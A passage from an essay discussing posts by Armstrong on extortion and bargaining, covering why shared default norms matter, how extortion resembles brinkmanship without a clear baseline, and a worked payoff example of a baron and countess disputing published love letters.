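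This may be a minor drawback among people who share the norm. *Extortion and trade negotiations* argues that agreeing on a default matters more than finding exactly the right one, because people can adjust to a default they know. For example, couples can relax if every photographer in town knows that he may not charge for suppressing a picture. If the norm allows such charges, couples who know this can draw their curtains.

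The drawback of relying on a baseline is greater where nobody agrees on a norm. In a later post, *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, Armstrong considers two superpowers in a contest that neither can leave and that has no clear default. He concludes that extortion is then essentially the same as brinkmanship, in which one side risks a mutually harmful breakdown to get better terms.

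The baron and the countess can end up in that position too. Suppose he sincerely believes that he is entitled to publish his own love letters, and asks her for 40, which would split equally the 120 that they save if he doesn't publish. She believes just as sincerely that lovers owe each other silence, and offers nothing. Each has resolved to accept no less than what they consider a fair share, so he publishes, and he gets −20 and she gets −100.
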